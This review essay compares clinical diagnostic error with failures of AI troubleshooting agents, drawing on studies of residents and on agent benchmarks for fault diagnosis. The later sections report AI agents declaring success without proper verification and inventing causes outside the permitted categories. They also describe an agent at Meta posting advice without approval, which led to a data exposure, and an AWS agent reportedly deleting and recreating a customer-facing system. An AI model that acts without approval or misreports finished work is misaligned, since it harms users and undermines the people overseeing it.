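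The researchers randomly assigned each resident to one of two two-hour exercises, one on diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea and the other on diseases that cause jaundice. For each written case, the residents listed findings for and against several diagnoses and picked the findings that would distinguish between those diagnoses. They then compared their lists with those of experts. A week later, the researchers showed every resident a case of either inflammatory bowel disease or viral hepatitis, hidden among unrelated cases. The residents then diagnosed six new cases. Three resembled inflammatory bowel disease and three resembled hepatitis, but all six patients had something else.

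| Average accuracy (0 to 1) | Resident had trained on this group of diseases | Resident had trained on the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Had just seen a similar-looking disease | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Had not just seen one | 0.41 | 0.36 |

Among residents who had just seen a similar-looking disease, those who had trained on the relevant group of diseases scored 0.16 higher (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.27). They also gave the disease they had just seen as their answer half as often. The difference depended on which diseases the residents had studied, as the knowledge view predicts. A general habit of careful comparison can't explain it, because every resident had practised comparing diagnoses.

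The bottom row fits that view less well. When nothing had misled the residents, training was associated with a gain of only 0.05, with an interval from a loss of 0.08 to a gain of 0.17. The training may have helped mostly by protecting them against the misleading case, though the gain could also be similar in both rows. Mamede and colleagues accept that recent exposure caused errors, but in their account bias and knowledge work together, because a doctor needs specific knowledge to reject the wrong disease that a recent case brings to mind. The experiment used written cases containing all the necessary information, and even the trained residents scored only about 0.40. Nobody knows how long the protection lasts beyond a week.

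Mamede and colleagues tested the knowledge of 62 residents in Rotterdam by giving them up to two seconds to decide whether a finding belonged to a disease. They split the residents into two equal groups by their scores on findings that distinguish similar diseases. Across four cases that resembled a disease they had just seen, residents in the higher-scoring group wrongly named that disease 0.35 times on average, compared with 0.97 times in the lower-scoring group. The groups had similar experience and both took about 79 seconds per case, so the higher-scoring residents didn't avoid errors by thinking longer.

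Mamede, Zandbergen and colleagues (2024), in *Role of knowledge and reasoning processes as predictors of resident physicians' susceptibility*, applied the same idea to anchoring. They tested the knowledge of 68 Dutch residents and a week later gave them six cases, three of which contained an early misleading detail. Residents who knew more of the features that distinguish one diagnosis from another were less likely to give the diagnosis that the detail suggested. In the cases without the detail, they did about as well as residents who knew fewer of these features.

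Both groups took longer on the misleading cases and were less confident about them. The students in the Emirates had read faster when the misleading detail came first, but they had been told to hurry. The Dutch residents seem to have sensed a problem, and those with more relevant knowledge were better at solving it. Knowledge wasn't randomly assigned in either Dutch experiment, so the better-informed residents may also have been more able or more motivated. The Brazilian experiment avoids this difficulty.

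### When following a misleading clue is reasonable

In *The stories the data can tell*, a commentary on the student experiment, Norman (2026) questions whether the students were biased. Only the researchers knew that the man's prostate cancer was a distraction. To the students it was another fact about the patient, and a history of prostate cancer makes a recurrence more likely. Norman argues that a program calculating probabilities from the same facts would also move towards cancer, and reports confirming this by modelling the cirrhosis case with AI. On this account, premature closure is just a label for how someone reached a wrong diagnosis. Al Essa and colleagues partly agree, since they blame the misleading information and see premature closure as its result.

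Norman is right that the history of cancer should have moved the students towards recurrent cancer, but how far also matters. If, for example, the other findings favour cirrhosis over recurrence by 50 to 1 and the history of cancer favours recurrence by 10 to 1, the odds formula for comparing two causes still favours cirrhosis by 5 to 1. A student who has to name one disease should still name cirrhosis, but with less confidence. Norman gives no figures from the model, so it isn't clear whether the cancer history outweighed everything else.

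A rational calculation also gives the same result whatever the order of the facts, so it can't explain why students read faster when the misleading detail came first. Norman acknowledges that order wouldn't affect the calculation, but considers the observed difference between early and late placement small.

The argument is stronger when the student lacks knowledge. The man in the case had an irregular liver and spider naevi, small clusters of blood vessels in the skin that are common in cirrhosis. A student who doesn't know what these signs mean has little to weigh against the history of cancer, and could reason well but still choose the wrong disease.

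### Following a fault through a system

*Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses AI agents' trajectories to study where the agents' investigations go wrong. The study covers microservice applications, which consist of many small programs (services) that call one another. A fault in one service can cause errors in several others, and the first alarm may come from a service with no fault of its own.

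For each of 500 injected faults, the researchers reconstructed the fault-propagation path, the route from the faulty service to the one that raised the alarm. They used their record of the injected faults, a map of which services call which, and telemetry from before and after each fault. The nodes on each path are the affected services, and directed edges show how the fault spread from one service to the next.

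The agents had to name the faulty service and describe the route. Lu and colleagues scored the services and the steps separately:

node F1 = 2 × (services in both routes) / (services in agent's route + services in true route)

edge F1 = 2 × (steps in both routes) / (steps in agent's route + steps in true route)

Suppose a fault spreads from storage to orders and from orders to checkout. An agent names all three services but links both storage and orders directly to checkout. Its node F1 is 2 × 3 / (3 + 3) = 1. Only one of its two links, orders to checkout, is right, so its edge F1 is 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.5. If it names storage as the cause, its answer still counts as correct by the usual accuracy measure.

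### What changed with a stronger model

Lu and colleagues ran nine harnesses with the model Qwen 3.5 Plus, and also ran one of them, ThinkDepth.ai, with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each of these ten setups ran on 500 faults, producing 5,000 trajectories. Switching ThinkDepth.ai from Qwen to Claude raised its accuracy from 79.2% to 90.0%. With Qwen, the top three harnesses were only 2 points apart, at 77.6% to 79.6%.

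The choice of harness still matters. The other six harnesses scored between 42.6% and 65.2%, so a poor harness lowered the score far more than the stronger model raised it. Some of these harnesses restrict the evidence an agent can gather. One issues no telemetry queries of its own, and another allows only three retrieval steps. In such cases, evidence is missing because of how an engineer designed the harness, regardless of what the model knows.

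The two models also differ in more than knowledge, so the overall gain is weak evidence of its cause. The results for each kind of fault are more informative. ThinkDepth.ai was right about resource faults, such as those involving memory or processing power, 94% of the time with Sonnet and 75% with Qwen. On faults in web requests, it was right 87% of the time with Sonnet and 88% with Qwen. To diagnose a resource fault, an agent usually has to examine a particular component's metrics. Sonnet did this in 82.8% of its investigations and Qwen in 16.6%. Qwen often listed the available metrics but rarely examined them, much like a doctor who has access to a test but doesn't know that it would distinguish two diseases.

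Sonnet also followed up on relevant evidence from the previous step more often than Qwen did, in 54.3% of steps against 24.9%. This difference is less clearly a matter of knowledge, since an agent that doesn't follow up may not understand the result, or may understand it and still continue with its earlier plan.

Failed investigations were longer than successful ones. With ThinkDepth.ai, Sonnet averaged 38.2 rounds of queries when it was wrong and 30.5 when it was right, and Qwen averaged 50.7 and 43.1. Hard faults probably explain some of the difference, since they take longer to investigate and are easier to get wrong. Even so, stopping too soon can't be the usual reason for these failures. An agent may still have settled on a cause early and kept querying, as the doctors who suspected vasculitis kept ordering scans.

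Correct answers also came with incomplete explanations. Among correct runs, the highest average edge F1 for any combination of harness and model was 0.67. Sonnet, the stronger model, found the faulty service more often than Qwen but was hardly better at describing how the fault spread, scoring 0.67 to Qwen's 0.66. An engineer who trusts the whole explanation because it names the right service may therefore be misled about how the fault spread.

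### Evidence that agents missed, misread or overrode

Lu and colleagues examined all 154 wrong diagnoses from ThinkDepth.ai, 50 with Sonnet and 104 with Qwen. They sorted the failures into three families by whether the agent never gathered the decisive evidence, misread it, or let unsupported reasoning override it. The table gives the share of failed runs with each problem. A run could have several problems, so adding the rows in a family doesn't give that family's rate.

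| Family | What went wrong | Sonnet | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never gathered | No comparison with the system's healthy state | 26.0% | 51.9% |
| Never gathered | No test of the claimed link between two services | 54.0% | 68.3% |
| Never gathered | No check of a specific resource or of restarts | 34.0% | 63.5% |
| Never gathered | No check whether other services had the same anomaly | 2.0% | 25.0% |
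| Never gathered | No search for the exact part that failed | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| Never gathered | No check that the cause came before the symptom | 4.0% | 8.7% |
| Misread | Silence or missing data taken as a sign of health | 30.0% | 44.2% |
| Misread | The most striking anomaly taken as the cause | 42.0% | 32.7% |
| Misread | Telemetry given the wrong meaning, such as confusing the calling service with the one called | 86.0% | 61.5% |
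| Overridden | Early hypothesis kept despite conflicting evidence | 28.0% | 34.6% |
| Overridden | A cause invented outside the permitted categories | 82.0% | 20.2% |
| Overridden | A source of evidence abandoned after an error or empty result | 0% | 12.5% |

A larger share of Qwen's failures involved evidence it never gathered, while a larger share of Sonnet's involved evidence it misread. But Sonnet had fewer than half as many failures, so it misinterpreted telemetry in fewer runs overall, with 43 (86.0% of its failures) compared with Qwen's 64 (61.5%). Invented causes were the exception, with 41 runs for Sonnet and 21 for Qwen.

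In one failed investigation, the agent reached the faulty service after more than 35 steps but didn't inspect its metrics. It then went back to the symptom and blamed a service that the fault had merely affected. A shorter list of the agent's steps might have made the investigation look thorough.

The researchers knew the true cause when they classified the failures, so the hindsight problem that Zwaan and colleagues found could apply here too. But the two people who classified the 154 trajectories chose identical sets of labels for 144 of them. They agreed partly because they had developed the labels together, and partly because many labels refer to something they could check, such as whether the agent ever queried a particular metric. Hindsight could still affect which queries they thought the agent should have made.

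In a second test system, the researchers also looked for the same problems in correct diagnoses. They found an average of 0.71 different problems per correct run and 3.29 per incorrect run across six harnesses and two models. Graber's review of 100 errors had no such comparison group. Harder faults may explain part of the difference, but agents became more accurate when Lu and colleagues added checks aimed at these problems.

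*Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), another test of troubleshooting agents, describes similar behaviour. Some agents retrieved useful evidence but misinterpreted it or gave it too little weight. Others confirmed that services could connect normally but didn't then check the configuration or request routing at the gateway. The researchers selected these examples deliberately, so the examples don't show how common such failures are.

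### Medical agents that ask for too little

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood cancer cases. Each case had three rounds, from a first outpatient visit to final treatment planning. In each round, a model had to request any evidence it wanted, one item at a time, before giving a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall.

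Models that obtained more of the available information tended to score higher (correlation 0.69). On average, the models obtained about 57% of this information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, when they could have requested the genetic results needed to choose a treatment. Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the main problem is a failure to seek information rather than a lack of medical knowledge.

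Their experiment can't establish the second part of that conclusion, because they never gave the models the complete information for the same cases. Chiu and colleagues did this with other medical cases, and accuracy rose sharply. The correlation may also arise because models that are better overall also ask better questions. Failing to request a genetic test may itself reflect a gap in medical knowledge.

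A similar comparison could distinguish these explanations for an AI agent's errors in computing. If an agent blames a memory leak for the repeated crashes of the nginx-thrift pod, an engineer could first tell it that the pod's memory limit is 16Mi, while the template's is 256Mi. If the agent then stops treating the leak as the full explanation, it had lacked evidence. If it doesn't, the engineer could add that a leak can't change a memory limit. If the agent changes its answer only then, it had lacked knowledge. If it still blames the leak alone, it has some other problem, which could reasonably be called anchoring.

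Braitsch and colleagues also report anchoring, but their measure is hard to interpret. Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 212 (66%) were still not fully right in the third round. But the third round required a more specific answer, so a model could improve its diagnosis and still count as anchored. By the same scoring, about half of the initially correct diagnoses got worse, mostly because the models named the right disease without the full subtype.

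The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.6 search the models' written reasoning for cognitive biases and other errors. It found them in only 89 of 1,008 evaluations (8.8%), with search satisficing, premature closure and anchoring among the most common. The search excluded incomplete investigations and missed findings, which the researchers measured in other ways. Those measurements showed that asking for too little information was widespread.

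### Anchoring in the stronger model

If anchoring came only from a lack of knowledge, it should become rarer as models improve. In Lu and colleagues' study, anchoring was present in 28.0% of Sonnet's 50 failures and 34.6% of Qwen's 104, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sonnet, the stronger model, failed less often, but when it did fail, anchoring was about as likely to be involved.

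Across all 500 investigations, though, anchoring contributed to about 14 failures with Sonnet (2.8%) and 36 with Qwen (7.2%), so it fell roughly in line with errors in general from Qwen to Sonnet. Sonnet's remaining failures were probably also on harder faults, where misleading evidence may be more common. In the cancer cases, some strong models corrected themselves well. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its early diagnoses that weren't fully right, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14. But these models differ in reasoning ability as well as knowledge, so such comparisons can't show which of the two helped. The Brazilian experiment with residents is more informative because it changed only what the doctors had studied.

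Some errors that look like anchoring come from missing evidence. Lu and colleagues describe an agent, running on a third model, that had to find a disk fault in a storage component. They write that it "anchors" on an advertising service that was always noisy. Yet their list of errors in that run doesn't include keeping a hypothesis despite conflicting evidence. The agent had collected little evidence that could conflict with its hypothesis, because it hadn't compared the advertising service with its normal state or checked the storage.

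In Sonnet's 14 anchored failures, by contrast, the researchers judged that the agent had conflicting evidence and kept its hypothesis anyway, so missing evidence can't fully explain them. Missing knowledge could still be the cause if the model didn't recognise that the evidence counted against its answer.

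## The view that the surrounding process causes diagnostic errors

Other safety researchers are more interested in why nobody corrected a doctor's wrong first hypothesis than in why the doctor formed it. They include Hardeep Singh, who studies diagnostic safety at a veterans' hospital in Houston, the National Academies committee that reported in 2015, and Richard Cook, a physician who wrote about accidents in medicine and other hazardous fields. They consider a wrong first hypothesis normal because many diseases look alike in their early stages. In their view, harm follows when later steps fail, such as when a doctor hands over a patient without mentioning a doubt, nobody acts on a test result, or the first doctor never learns how the case ended.

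It was Singh who defined diagnostic error as a missed opportunity. *Missed diagnostic opportunities and English general practice* places such opportunities within an "evolving" diagnostic process, so a wrong first guess is not enough to count as an error. The argument can be put as a product of two probabilities:

P(wrong diagnosis persists) = P(first hypothesis wrong) × P(nobody corrects it | first hypothesis wrong)

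Suppose 20% of first hypotheses are wrong and later steps correct 90% of those errors. Then 2% of patients keep a wrong diagnosis. If later steps correct only 80% of the errors, that share doubles to 4%, even though the doctors reason as well as before.

Cook's *How Complex Systems Fail* describes hospitals and power plants as having many layers of defence, such as backup equipment, training and procedures. These layers stop most small failures, and a disaster requires several failures together. When a patient's own doctor spots a missed X-ray finding in time, one of these layers has worked. Graber's review of 100 errors is also consistent with this account, since most of the errors had system-related factors.

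A weakness of this view is that a reviewer can nearly always name a later step that might have caught a mistake. The view is more convincing if strengthening those steps leads to more corrections.

### Hand-offs and diagnostic momentum

Diagnostic momentum is the tendency of a diagnosis to seem more certain as it passes from one person to the next, without new evidence. This happened to the vasculitis diagnosis as the pathologist's doubts and the word "provisional" were dropped. Graber, Castro and colleagues (2024), in *Root cause analysis of cases involving diagnosis*, warn that hand-offs often lose or distort information. They class uncritically accepting an existing diagnosis as anchoring, but momentum can build without any one doctor reasoning badly, because each may simply trust the previous colleague.

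The odds formula shows how doctors can become more confident in a diagnosis without new evidence. Suppose the evidence makes vasculitis twice as likely as a tumour, and a doctor writes "vasculitis" in the notes. A second doctor reads the entry, treats it as an independent opinion and triples the odds to 6 to 1. A third reads both doctors' entries and triples the odds again to 18 to 1. Nobody has ordered a test in the meantime, so the odds should still be 2 to 1.

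AI agents add a new hand-off, from the agent to the engineer. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at Kiro, Amazon's AI coding service. Within 14 minutes an agent had written a diagnosis with supporting evidence, and the engineer on call only had to read it and choose what to do. The diagnosis left two explanations open, a software bug or a change in capacity, which is a good defence against diagnostic momentum. But the agent had also ruled out every other hypothesis, and an engineer can't confirm that without checking some of the evidence. The account comes from a developer on the team that runs the service, so it is better evidence of how such a hand-off works than of how often the agent is right.

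### Following up test results

In **closed-loop follow-up**, someone tracks an abnormal result until the patient has had the next test or treatment. Sending the result to a doctor isn't enough, because the sender doesn't learn whether the patient got that care. Graber and colleagues describe a system at Kaiser Permanente in Southern California that checks whether patients with blood in their stool have an endoscopy and whether men with rising PSA, a possible sign of prostate cancer, see a urologist.

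Many clinics lack such systems. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* (Khan, Bradford and colleagues, 2025), a review that Singh co-wrote, reports that clinics have been slow to adopt tools for making sure that follow-up happens. In *Primary Care Practitioner Perceptions on the Follow-up of Abnormal Cancer Screening*, only 40 of 275 US practitioners (14.5%) said their practice automatically alerted them when a patient was overdue for follow-up of an abnormal cervical screening result.

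**Safety-netting** involves the patient in checking the diagnosis. The doctor explains which symptoms should prompt a return, and how soon. For example, a doctor who thinks a child has a harmless virus may tell the parents to come back at once if the child becomes drowsy or stops drinking. A wrong diagnosis can then be corrected quickly, provided the parents understand the advice and can get another appointment.

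*Effectiveness of One-Way Text Messaging on Attendance to Follow-Up Cervical Cancer Screening* reports a randomised trial in Tanzania of 689 women who had tested positive for human papillomavirus, which can cause cervical cancer, and needed another screening. The researchers sent text messages to 350 of them and none to the other 339. The messages made practically no difference to attendance. Within 30 days of their appointments, 84 women in the text-message group (24.0%) and 80 in the control group (23.6%) had attended.

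After the trial, staff traced the women in both groups who had not come. Another 155 attended after a phone call and 11 after a home visit, and 208 took their own samples at home. This brought the share of women who had a follow-up screening to 77.9%. Both groups received the same tracing, so its exact effect is unknown, and some women might have come late anyway. But the 208 women who took samples at home probably would not have done so without the visits. The text messages were one-way, while the tracers found out who was missing and kept trying to reach them.

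A larger US trial with a proper comparison group, led by Atlas (2023), supports active outreach. According to the National Cancer Institute, it included 11,980 primary care patients who were overdue for follow-up of an abnormal screening test for breast, cervical, colorectal or lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned 44 practices to usual care or to one of three programmes. The first used only reminders in the electronic record. The second added outreach to patients, which The ASCO Post's *Primary Care Intervention to Improve Follow-up of Overdue Abnormal Cancer Screening* describes as a letter in week 2 and a phone call in week 4. The third also gave patients a navigator, who helped them get to their tests. Reminders combined with outreach improved timely follow-up, with or without a navigator. The trial measured whether patients completed their follow-up, which is a step towards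 a correct diagnosis but doesn't guarantee one.

In the vasculitis case, a tracking system would have recorded every follow-up scan as complete. What failed was the interpretation.

An AI agent could write a safety net into its diagnosis. For example, an agent that attributes the nginx-thrift pod's crashes to a memory leak could add that someone should reopen the case if a new pod is killed before using 256Mi. The harness would have to store and check that condition, since the agent may not remember it in a later session. This is an inference from medicine, and the trials of patient follow-up can't show how well it would work in computing.

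### How a hospital reviews a diagnostic error

When a diagnostic error harms a patient, the hospital may hold a formal root cause analysis. The 2024 guide by Graber, Croskerry and colleagues adapts the usual procedure to cover the doctors' reasoning as well as the organisation around them. Staff first make sure the patient is safe, inform the family and preserve the records. Reviewers then decide whether the case was a diagnostic error, and whether it calls for a safety review or a disciplinary one. They should base that choice on what the clinicians decided and did, not on how badly the case ended.

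A team of about four to six people carries out the safety review. Unlike the teams for most hospital reviews, it includes the clinicians who treated the patient and a physician who understands diagnostic reasoning. At a minimum, the team interviews the patient or family. Interviews customarily take place within 72 hours, but they should begin immediately if possible, because people soon forget what else was happening that day. The interviewer asks the clinicians what they considered first, what else came to mind and how certain they were.

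The team then goes through the diagnostic process stage by stage, from access to care and history-taking to tests, referral and follow-up, and marks where it broke down. To organise the possible reasons, the guide recommends a fishbone diagram, which has the error at the head and groups of contributing factors along the spine. Applied to the vasculitis case, the four recommended groups might contain these entries:

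| Group | Possible contributing factor |
|---|---|
| The case | The first biopsy really did show inflammation |
| The patient | He felt well for the next month |
| The context of care | The pathologist's doubts did not properly reach the treating team |
| Clinical reasoning | The doctors took improvement on steroids as support for vasculitis |

The review must end with at least one high-priority recommendation. For this case, the team might require pathologists to state their certainty in the report, or clinicians to make a new differential diagnosis whenever a mass grows during treatment.

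Reviewers still know how the case ended, so the hindsight effect that Zwaan and colleagues measured applies here too. In their guide, Graber and colleagues suggest pairing a missed diagnosis with a case in which doctors recognised the same disease promptly, and asking what differed, which gives reviewers a small comparison group. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet compared the effects of the remedies they list.

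### Cook's objection to a single root cause

Cook writes that "post-accident attribution to a 'root cause' is fundamentally wrong" because an accident in a well-defended system needs several contributing failures. Each failure is necessary, but none is sufficient alone. He argues that calling one of them the root cause reflects a social need to blame something specific more than how the accident happened.

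Reviewers who pick the last human action as the cause tend to recommend a measure that blocks that action. Cook thinks this achieves little, because the same combination of failures is unlikely to recur and the new measure makes the system more complicated. The fishbone diagram partly answers his objection, because it has room for many causes. Graber and colleagues open their guide with a passage from Cook.

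Kitchen Soap's *Each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012), a blog post about software operations, agrees with Cook and suggests why engineers still settle for one cause. They may be uncomfortable discussing mistakes and want to end the investigation, or the failure may be too complex to keep in mind.

Cook's argument is compatible with tests such as SREGym, where the injected fault is the one right answer, if each uses "cause" to answer a different question. The webhook is the right answer to why the nginx-thrift pods have a limit of 16Mi, and an engineer who needs to restore the service should look there. Engineers trying to prevent another outage would also ask who could install such a webhook, why no test caught it, and why no alert compared the pods with their template. An agent can get a perfect score for identifying the webhook without answering any of these questions.

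The agent is also a new part of the system. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) responds to a proposal that agents respond to failures first and call in humans only when they get stuck. He says this would automate control of the system with some of the most complex software ever built. Cook had warned that new technology introduced to remove frequent small failures often creates rare, larger ones. We can't tell from either argument how often AI agents will cause such failures.

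### Twelve pitfalls in 1,675 agent runs

The process around an AI model includes its harness and, in some designs, other agents. *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) looks for agent errors in both, as well as in the model's reasoning. It uses OpenRCA, a set of 335 failures from telecom, banking and online-market systems. An agent has to name the faulty component, the time of the fault and the reason for it.

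OpenRCA's own harness divides the work between two agents. A Controller plans the investigation and sends written instructions to an Executor, which turns them into Python code, runs it on the telemetry and sends back a written summary. Neither agent sees how the other produced its message. Kim and colleagues ran all 335 cases with five models, for a total of 1,675 runs. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got all three parts right in 12.5% of cases, and the worst, Claude Sonnet 4, in 3.9%. Stronger models have since appeared.

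Another AI model labelled the runs by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent had skipped a relevant component, and the researchers verified each classification. They identified 12 pitfalls. The figures below are shares of runs, except those for the three pitfalls between agents, which are shares of the individual steps examined.

| Where it arises | Pitfall | Overall | Range across models |
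|---|---|---|---|
| Within one agent | Misinterpreting what the data mean | 71.2% | 66.9–79.5% |
| Within one agent | Skipping a relevant component or metric | 63.9% | 53.7–73.5% |
| Within one agent | Mistaking a symptom for the cause | 39.9% | 34.2–45.4% |
| Within one agent | Writing code that doesn't run correctly | 27.2% | 1.8–65.5% |
| Within one agent | Relying on one type of telemetry | 26.9% | 12.2–39.3% |
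| Within one agent | Analysing the wrong time window | 23.3% | 14.0–33.9% |
| Within one agent | Not checking a finding against another source | 18.6% | 11.9–35.4% |
| Between agents | Writing code that doesn't match the instruction | 18.8% | 0.5–25.5% |
| Between agents | Repeating an approach that has failed | 8.3% | 0–17.6% |
| Between agents | Misunderstanding what the other agent's results represent | 3.4% | 0–6.4% |
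| Environment | Running out of steps | 4.1% | 0–10.4% |
| Environment | Running out of memory | 2 of 41 banking cases | — |

The two most common pitfalls occurred in every model at rates above 50%. The rates of other pitfalls varied widely by model. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never wrote faulty code or misread an instruction, while Claude Sonnet 4 often did both.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the two common pitfalls come from the shared harness rather than from the models, because the pitfalls persisted across five models. But the models could share a weakness, or the cases could be hard for any investigator. Separating the harness's effect from the model's requires changing one and keeping the other fixed. Lu and colleagues did this and found that one model's accuracy depended heavily on its harness. Their result is better evidence that the harness matters, but it doesn't show that the harness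 causes these two pitfalls.

Kim and colleagues also tested two prompts with Claude Sonnet 4 on 70 banking tasks. One was a template that required a hypothesis for each type of metric, and the other described common pitfalls. With the template, the agent looked at more kinds of data but still misinterpreted them, and neither prompt meaningfully improved its diagnoses.

Changing the hand-off between the agents worked better. The Executor returned its code and complete output, including error messages, and the Controller passed on its full analysis. This resembles giving a consultant the original scan as well as the referring doctor's summary of it. Pitfalls between the agents fell by about 15 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 14 with GPT-5 mini. Runs also took 22.3% less time because the agents needed fewer steps.

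The gain in correct diagnoses was small. On the banking cases in this experiment, fully correct answers rose from 0 to 2 with GPT-5 mini, from 1 to 3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 2 to 3 with Solar Pro 2. Better hand-offs clearly reduced hand-off errors, but the experiment provides little evidence of how much they improve diagnosis, because so few answers were correct.

### Stopping early and declaring success

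Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, examined what happens at the end of an investigation. They used a list of 14 failure types to label 310 trajectories from ITBench, a test in which agents diagnose Kubernetes failures. Each agent could name several causes, and they scored recall, the share of the true causes its answer included.

| Model | Trajectories | Mean recall | Types of failure per failed run |
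|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 75.5% | 2.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 105 | 28.6% | 4.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 105 | 12.4% | 5.3 |

Gemini 3 Flash often found the right signals but declared success without checking them properly. Its failed runs showed a 52% increase in incorrect verification compared with its successful ones. Kimi K2 had more trouble stopping at the right time. Its failed runs showed a 46% increase in ending too early and a 43% increase in not recognising when the task was finished, so some runs ended just before a solution and others looped. Sebin and colleagues don't specify whether these increases are relative or in percentage points.

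Comparing failed runs with successful ones showed that some apparent faults were harmless. More than 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs contained repeated steps, so a reviewer who read only the failures might have blamed the repetition for them. Engineers also repeat steps, such as checking the same metric several times to see whether a service is recovering.

The researchers are less clear about verification. They call incorrect verification fatal and the strongest predictor of failure across all three models, but later list it among the failures agents can recover from. As in the other trajectory studies, hard cases may also explain part of the association between incorrect verification and failure.

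They mainly recommend taking the decision to finish away from the model. The harness would let an agent close an incident only after a tool had confirmed, for example, that the alert had cleared. That would stop an agent from declaring success while users still see errors. It wouldn't confirm the diagnosis, since a repair can work even when the agent has named the wrong cause. To confirm the diagnosis, the harness would also have to require an observation that distinguishes between possible causes, such as the memory limit of a new pod.

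### Advice that an agent posted at Meta

In March 2026, The Information reported an incident at Meta, based on internal messages and an incident report. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum. A software engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyse it, and the agent posted its advice there without the engineer's approval. According to Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026), the employee who asked the question then acted on the advice. For almost two hours, engineers could see company and user data they were not authorised to see. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* gives the time as over two hours.

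Meta confirmed the incident and gave it the second-highest severity rating on its internal scale, but said that "no user data was mishandled". There was reportedly no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. Privacy Guides reports that an employee said other security issues contributed to the severity.

The engineer did not review the answer before it appeared on the forum, and the employee who applied the advice either did not check it or did not check it well enough. The access controls then allowed the mistake to expose sensitive data. Stricter controls might have prevented this even after both people had missed the problem. In Cook's terms, "the AI gave bad advice" is a true but incomplete explanation.

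Amazon drew the same distinction in its account of an outage on its shopping site the same month. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four severe incidents in one week. An internal document written for a meeting first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still calls the cause "unrelated to AI" and blames systems that let a user's error spread too far.

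Both the advice and the lack of containment could have been necessary for the outage. If so, Amazon is right that better containment would have limited the damage, but the advice still contributed. Nobody checked the wiki against the current system before the engineer acted.

Amazon also disputes the role its Kiro AI agent played in an outage of one AWS service in December 2025. It attributes the outage to a misconfigured access role that gave an engineer overly broad permissions, and says any developer tool could have caused the same problem. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the engineer didn't need a second person's approval, though such changes normally require it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

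## Whether reflection, checklists and self-checks improve a diagnosis

The easiest way to catch a wrong diagnosis is to have the doctor or agent who made it check it again. The three views of diagnostic error predict different results from this recheck. If shortcuts cause most errors, the doctor already knows enough to find the mistake, so a reminder to look again should often work. If missing knowledge causes most errors, a second look will reveal little new unless the check also supplies facts about the diseases in question. If the surrounding process matters most, a check should help mainly when it makes someone gather new evidence.

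Researchers have tested four kinds of check. Warnings about bias teach people to notice errors such as premature closure in their own thinking. Instructions to slow down require only more time and care. In structured reflection, people write down which findings support each possible diagnosis, which contradict it and which it leaves unexplained. Checklists for a specific complaint, such as breathlessness, list the diseases that can cause it, so they add medical content as well as a procedure.

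### Warnings about bias and advice to slow down

Croskerry proposed training doctors in cognitive forcing, which means recognising a situation where a particular bias is likely and applying a countermeasure. For example, a doctor who has found one fracture on an X-ray deliberately looks for another.

Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014), in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, tested a 90-minute seminar on satisfaction of search and availability bias with 191 final-year medical students in Canada. Of these, 145 attended the seminar and 46 had the time for private study. More than three weeks later, all of them diagnosed six cases in a computer-based exam. Two cases contained two problems each, such as a heart attack together with an irregular heart rhythm. Two had an uncommon cause that was easy to mistake for a common one. The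 last two had only one problem each, to catch students who had learned to search too much.

The seminar made no significant difference. In the cases with two problems, 52% of the trained students and 48% of the others searched for a second one. In the cases with an uncommon cause, 45% of each group found it. Where there was no second problem, 64% of the trained students and 77% of the others named one. Many students were evidently willing to keep looking but couldn't tell a real second problem from an imaginary one, as we would expect if the knowledge view is right.

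The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Its size gave it an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points, which is a large effect to expect from one seminar. Sherbino and colleagues also didn't assign students at random. They trained the first eight groups to arrive but not the next three. They suggest that beginners may already reason slowly and deliberately, in which case training against fast shortcuts would have had little to correct. Experienced doctors might benefit more.

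Norman (2016), in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning*, concludes that teaching people to recognise biases doesn't reduce diagnostic errors, while helping them reorganise their knowledge has small but consistent benefits. In his 2026 commentary, Norman still sees little evidence for bias training. He is not a neutral judge, because he co-wrote the Sherbino trial and has argued against the shortcut view for years. Results outside medicine are somewhat better. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, combined 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants and found a small average benefit of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Students can therefore learn to resist some biases, but this doesn't show that they would diagnose patients better.

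Telling doctors to slow down has not made their diagnoses noticeably more accurate. Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014), in *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, gave 20 written cases to 204 second-year residents at three Canadian medical schools. They told the 2010 group to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and the 2011 group to be careful, thorough and reflective. The quick group diagnosed 44.5% of cases correctly, and the careful group 45.0%.

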